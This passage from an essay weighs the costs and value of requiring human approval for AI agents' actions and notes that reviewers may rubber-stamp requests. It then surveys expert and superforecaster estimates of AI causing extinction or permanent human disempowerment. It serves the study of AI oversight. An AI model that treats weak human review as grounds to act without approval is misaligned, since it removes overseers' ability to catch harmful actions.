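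The strength of this argument depends on how much of the benefit requires autonomy. If an AI designs a drug in a week and people then spend a month checking it, they have still saved years, and the check has delayed the drug by only a month. Requiring a human check loses much more of the benefit where people can't keep up at all, as in defending a computer network against an attack that lasts seconds. Restrictions that make sense for drug design could leave the network undefended.

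A different objection is that approval becomes a formality. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight that the policies require. The policies may even do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable. The same could happen with AI agents. Someone who receives 480 requests in an eight-hour day has one minute for each. If one in 1,000 is harmful, that person will approve harmless requests for about two days before a harmful one arrives, and may have stopped reading the requests by then.

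Green would require agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using it and to show that any proposed oversight works. Companies could apply the same principle to agents by adding harmful test requests to the ones reviewers see and measuring how many they catch. If reviewers catch few, the company could send them fewer requests and give them more time. These changes answer the objection better than removing approval, because ineffective review is no evidence that the agent is safe. But they reduce the savings that made autonomy attractive.

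### What experts and forecasters expect

Surveys could in principle supply the probabilities that the break-even calculation lacks. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. They also asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause this outcome, and the median answer was 10%.

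The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Its higher figure suggests that mentioning control made the danger easier to imagine, or that researchers had no settled estimate to report. Most of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted didn't reply, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject than the rest.

Superforecasters, people who have predicted other events unusually well, have been less worried. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament held from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The gap barely narrowed over months of debate.

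Later events give some reason to doubt the lower figure. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. If the danger grows with capability, forecasters who underestimated the speed of progress may also have underestimated the danger, though the first error doesn't prove the second.

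Experts' views of the risk may also depend on how familiar they are with the arguments. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that they tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument about instrumental goals described earlier. Experts who haven't heard of it can still be right about the risk, but their average answer doesn't show what they would think after considering the argument.

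More recent forecasts are often less precise. In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that AI might be able to improve itself without human help within a year, and that such a rapid change would probably kill everyone. He based the date on METR's estimate for Anthropic, but acknowledged that the estimate could be wrong or progress could hit an obstacle.

None of these questions was about autonomy itself. Grace and colleagues came closest by asking about control, but they didn't specify what the systems would be allowed to do, over what time horizon, or how independently. Someone could answer 10% because they expect companies to give AI complete freedom, or because they think careful restrictions would fail. To measure how much risk experts think autonomy adds, a survey would have to ask how likely the same harm is from one system with and without a particular freedom.
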